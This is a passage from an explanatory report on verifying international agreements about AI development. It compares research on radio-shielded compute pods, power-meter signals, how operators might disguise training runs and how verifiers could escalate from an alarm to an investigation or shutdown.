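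Each pod would need protection against hidden links. A connection of about 500 megabits per second, similar to a 5G phone's, could be enough for some distributed training, so the paper suggests metal enclosures that block radio signals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses using encrypted connections between components instead, to limit how many AI chips could work together. That would require secure hardware features, whereas operators could fit bandwidth limits to existing sites.

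Colocation tenants might find the limits unacceptable. A film studio that renders video or a bank that copies its databases every night needs a fast connection, so its landlord could not put it in a pod. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI chips and other computers in separate data centers, partly because power-hungry non-AI work would make site-wide power readings useless. A less drastic version would give AI tenants their own hall, with its own power feed, cooling loop and network connection. This might require expensive rewiring in existing buildings, and smaller tenants could lose the flexibility that made shared space attractive.

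### The disagreement over aggregate signals

Researchers disagree about how much a verifier can learn from power and other signals that summarize many calculations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges many of these signals "easily spoofable". It suggests that an operator might disguise training as serving by making it 20% slower, which a determined state could tolerate. Cankaya expects that even if nobody could fake the signals, totals such as the share of computing used for training would reveal too little about whether an operator is following detailed rules. Kimpson and colleagues are more optimistic, because hiding training from their simulated site meter was difficult and expensive.

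They are partly answering different questions:

| | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Cankaya | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | A state that can run any code and accept slower training | A state that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden | An operator who knows the detector and alters the training run to avoid it |
| **Rule** | No training run above a certain size | Only approved models, and no forbidden uses | No undeclared large training run |
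| **Verifier's access** | External sensors, with or without temporary access to code | Network taps, stored records, re-runs and physical guarding | One secure power meter |

Cankaya's hardest case is an approved model that someone uses for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The chips do the same kind of calculation as for any other user, so a power meter can't detect the misuse. Kimpson and colleagues claim only to determine whether training is taking place, and Cankaya's objection is much weaker for a rule about training alone.

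The other disagreement is about how much overhead hiding a training run adds. The 20% figure is a judgment without experimental support. The 93% that Kimpson and colleagues measured for the most effective strategy is better supported, though it comes from a very small model. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that a state might accept training that takes twice as long, so even 93% might not deter it. The detection rate is stronger evidence for the optimists, because the tracker still caught most of those runs within a day. However, a simulation dominated by one run offers little reassurance about detecting a job with a 1% share.

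The two sides disagree less when inspectors have access to the operator's code or chips. The same paper that calls these signals easy to fake says they could be robust once inspectors have recorded permitted work on the operator's own chips. The operator would then have to imitate a specific job, which is harder than just making training look like something else. Kimpson's H200 test supports this, although his operator did not adapt its disguises to the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* takes a middle position. It describes sorting work into training and serving as too coarse to enforce detailed rules, but useful for an agreement that limits only large-scale development.

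### Responding to an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm from the signature check to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The alarm means that the chip did something that was not in its declaration, perhaps because the operator made a mistake or had to depart from the plan for a good reason. It does not show that the work was training, since the check also flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates and so trained nothing.

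*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists increasingly severe responses to an alarm. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts like those in past arms-control agreements. At a mixed site, an explanation might resolve many alarms, for example if a tenant had installed a new model that nobody had recorded.

If the explanation was unconvincing, the verifier would focus on the racks and hours in question. It could re-run more of the declared work, interview staff and add meters. The IAEA does something similar when it asks a nuclear facility to take a new inventory of its material, which is slow and expensive. The delay and expense give operators a reason to keep accurate declarations. Traffic commitments would help at this stage because the operator could not rewrite the record of what had entered and left the cluster around the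 time of the alarm.

According to Cankaya, an operator that can't produce data matching a hash has failed the check outright. If a re-run gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the investigation continues. He argues that it has to end with a definite answer, because a cheater could otherwise blame every discrepancy on a malfunction.

Further steps would be more intrusive. Inspectors might read the code themselves, which ordinary checks would avoid, or demand that the operator switch off some chips while they investigated. Partial penalties for unexplained alarms could discourage an operator from committing many small, ambiguous violations.

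A shutdown would be especially difficult at a shared site. Cutting the power to one building could stop a bank's databases or a hospital's records system along with the suspected training job. If the AI racks had their own feed, the verifier could ask for only those to be switched off, and the other tenants' systems would keep running.
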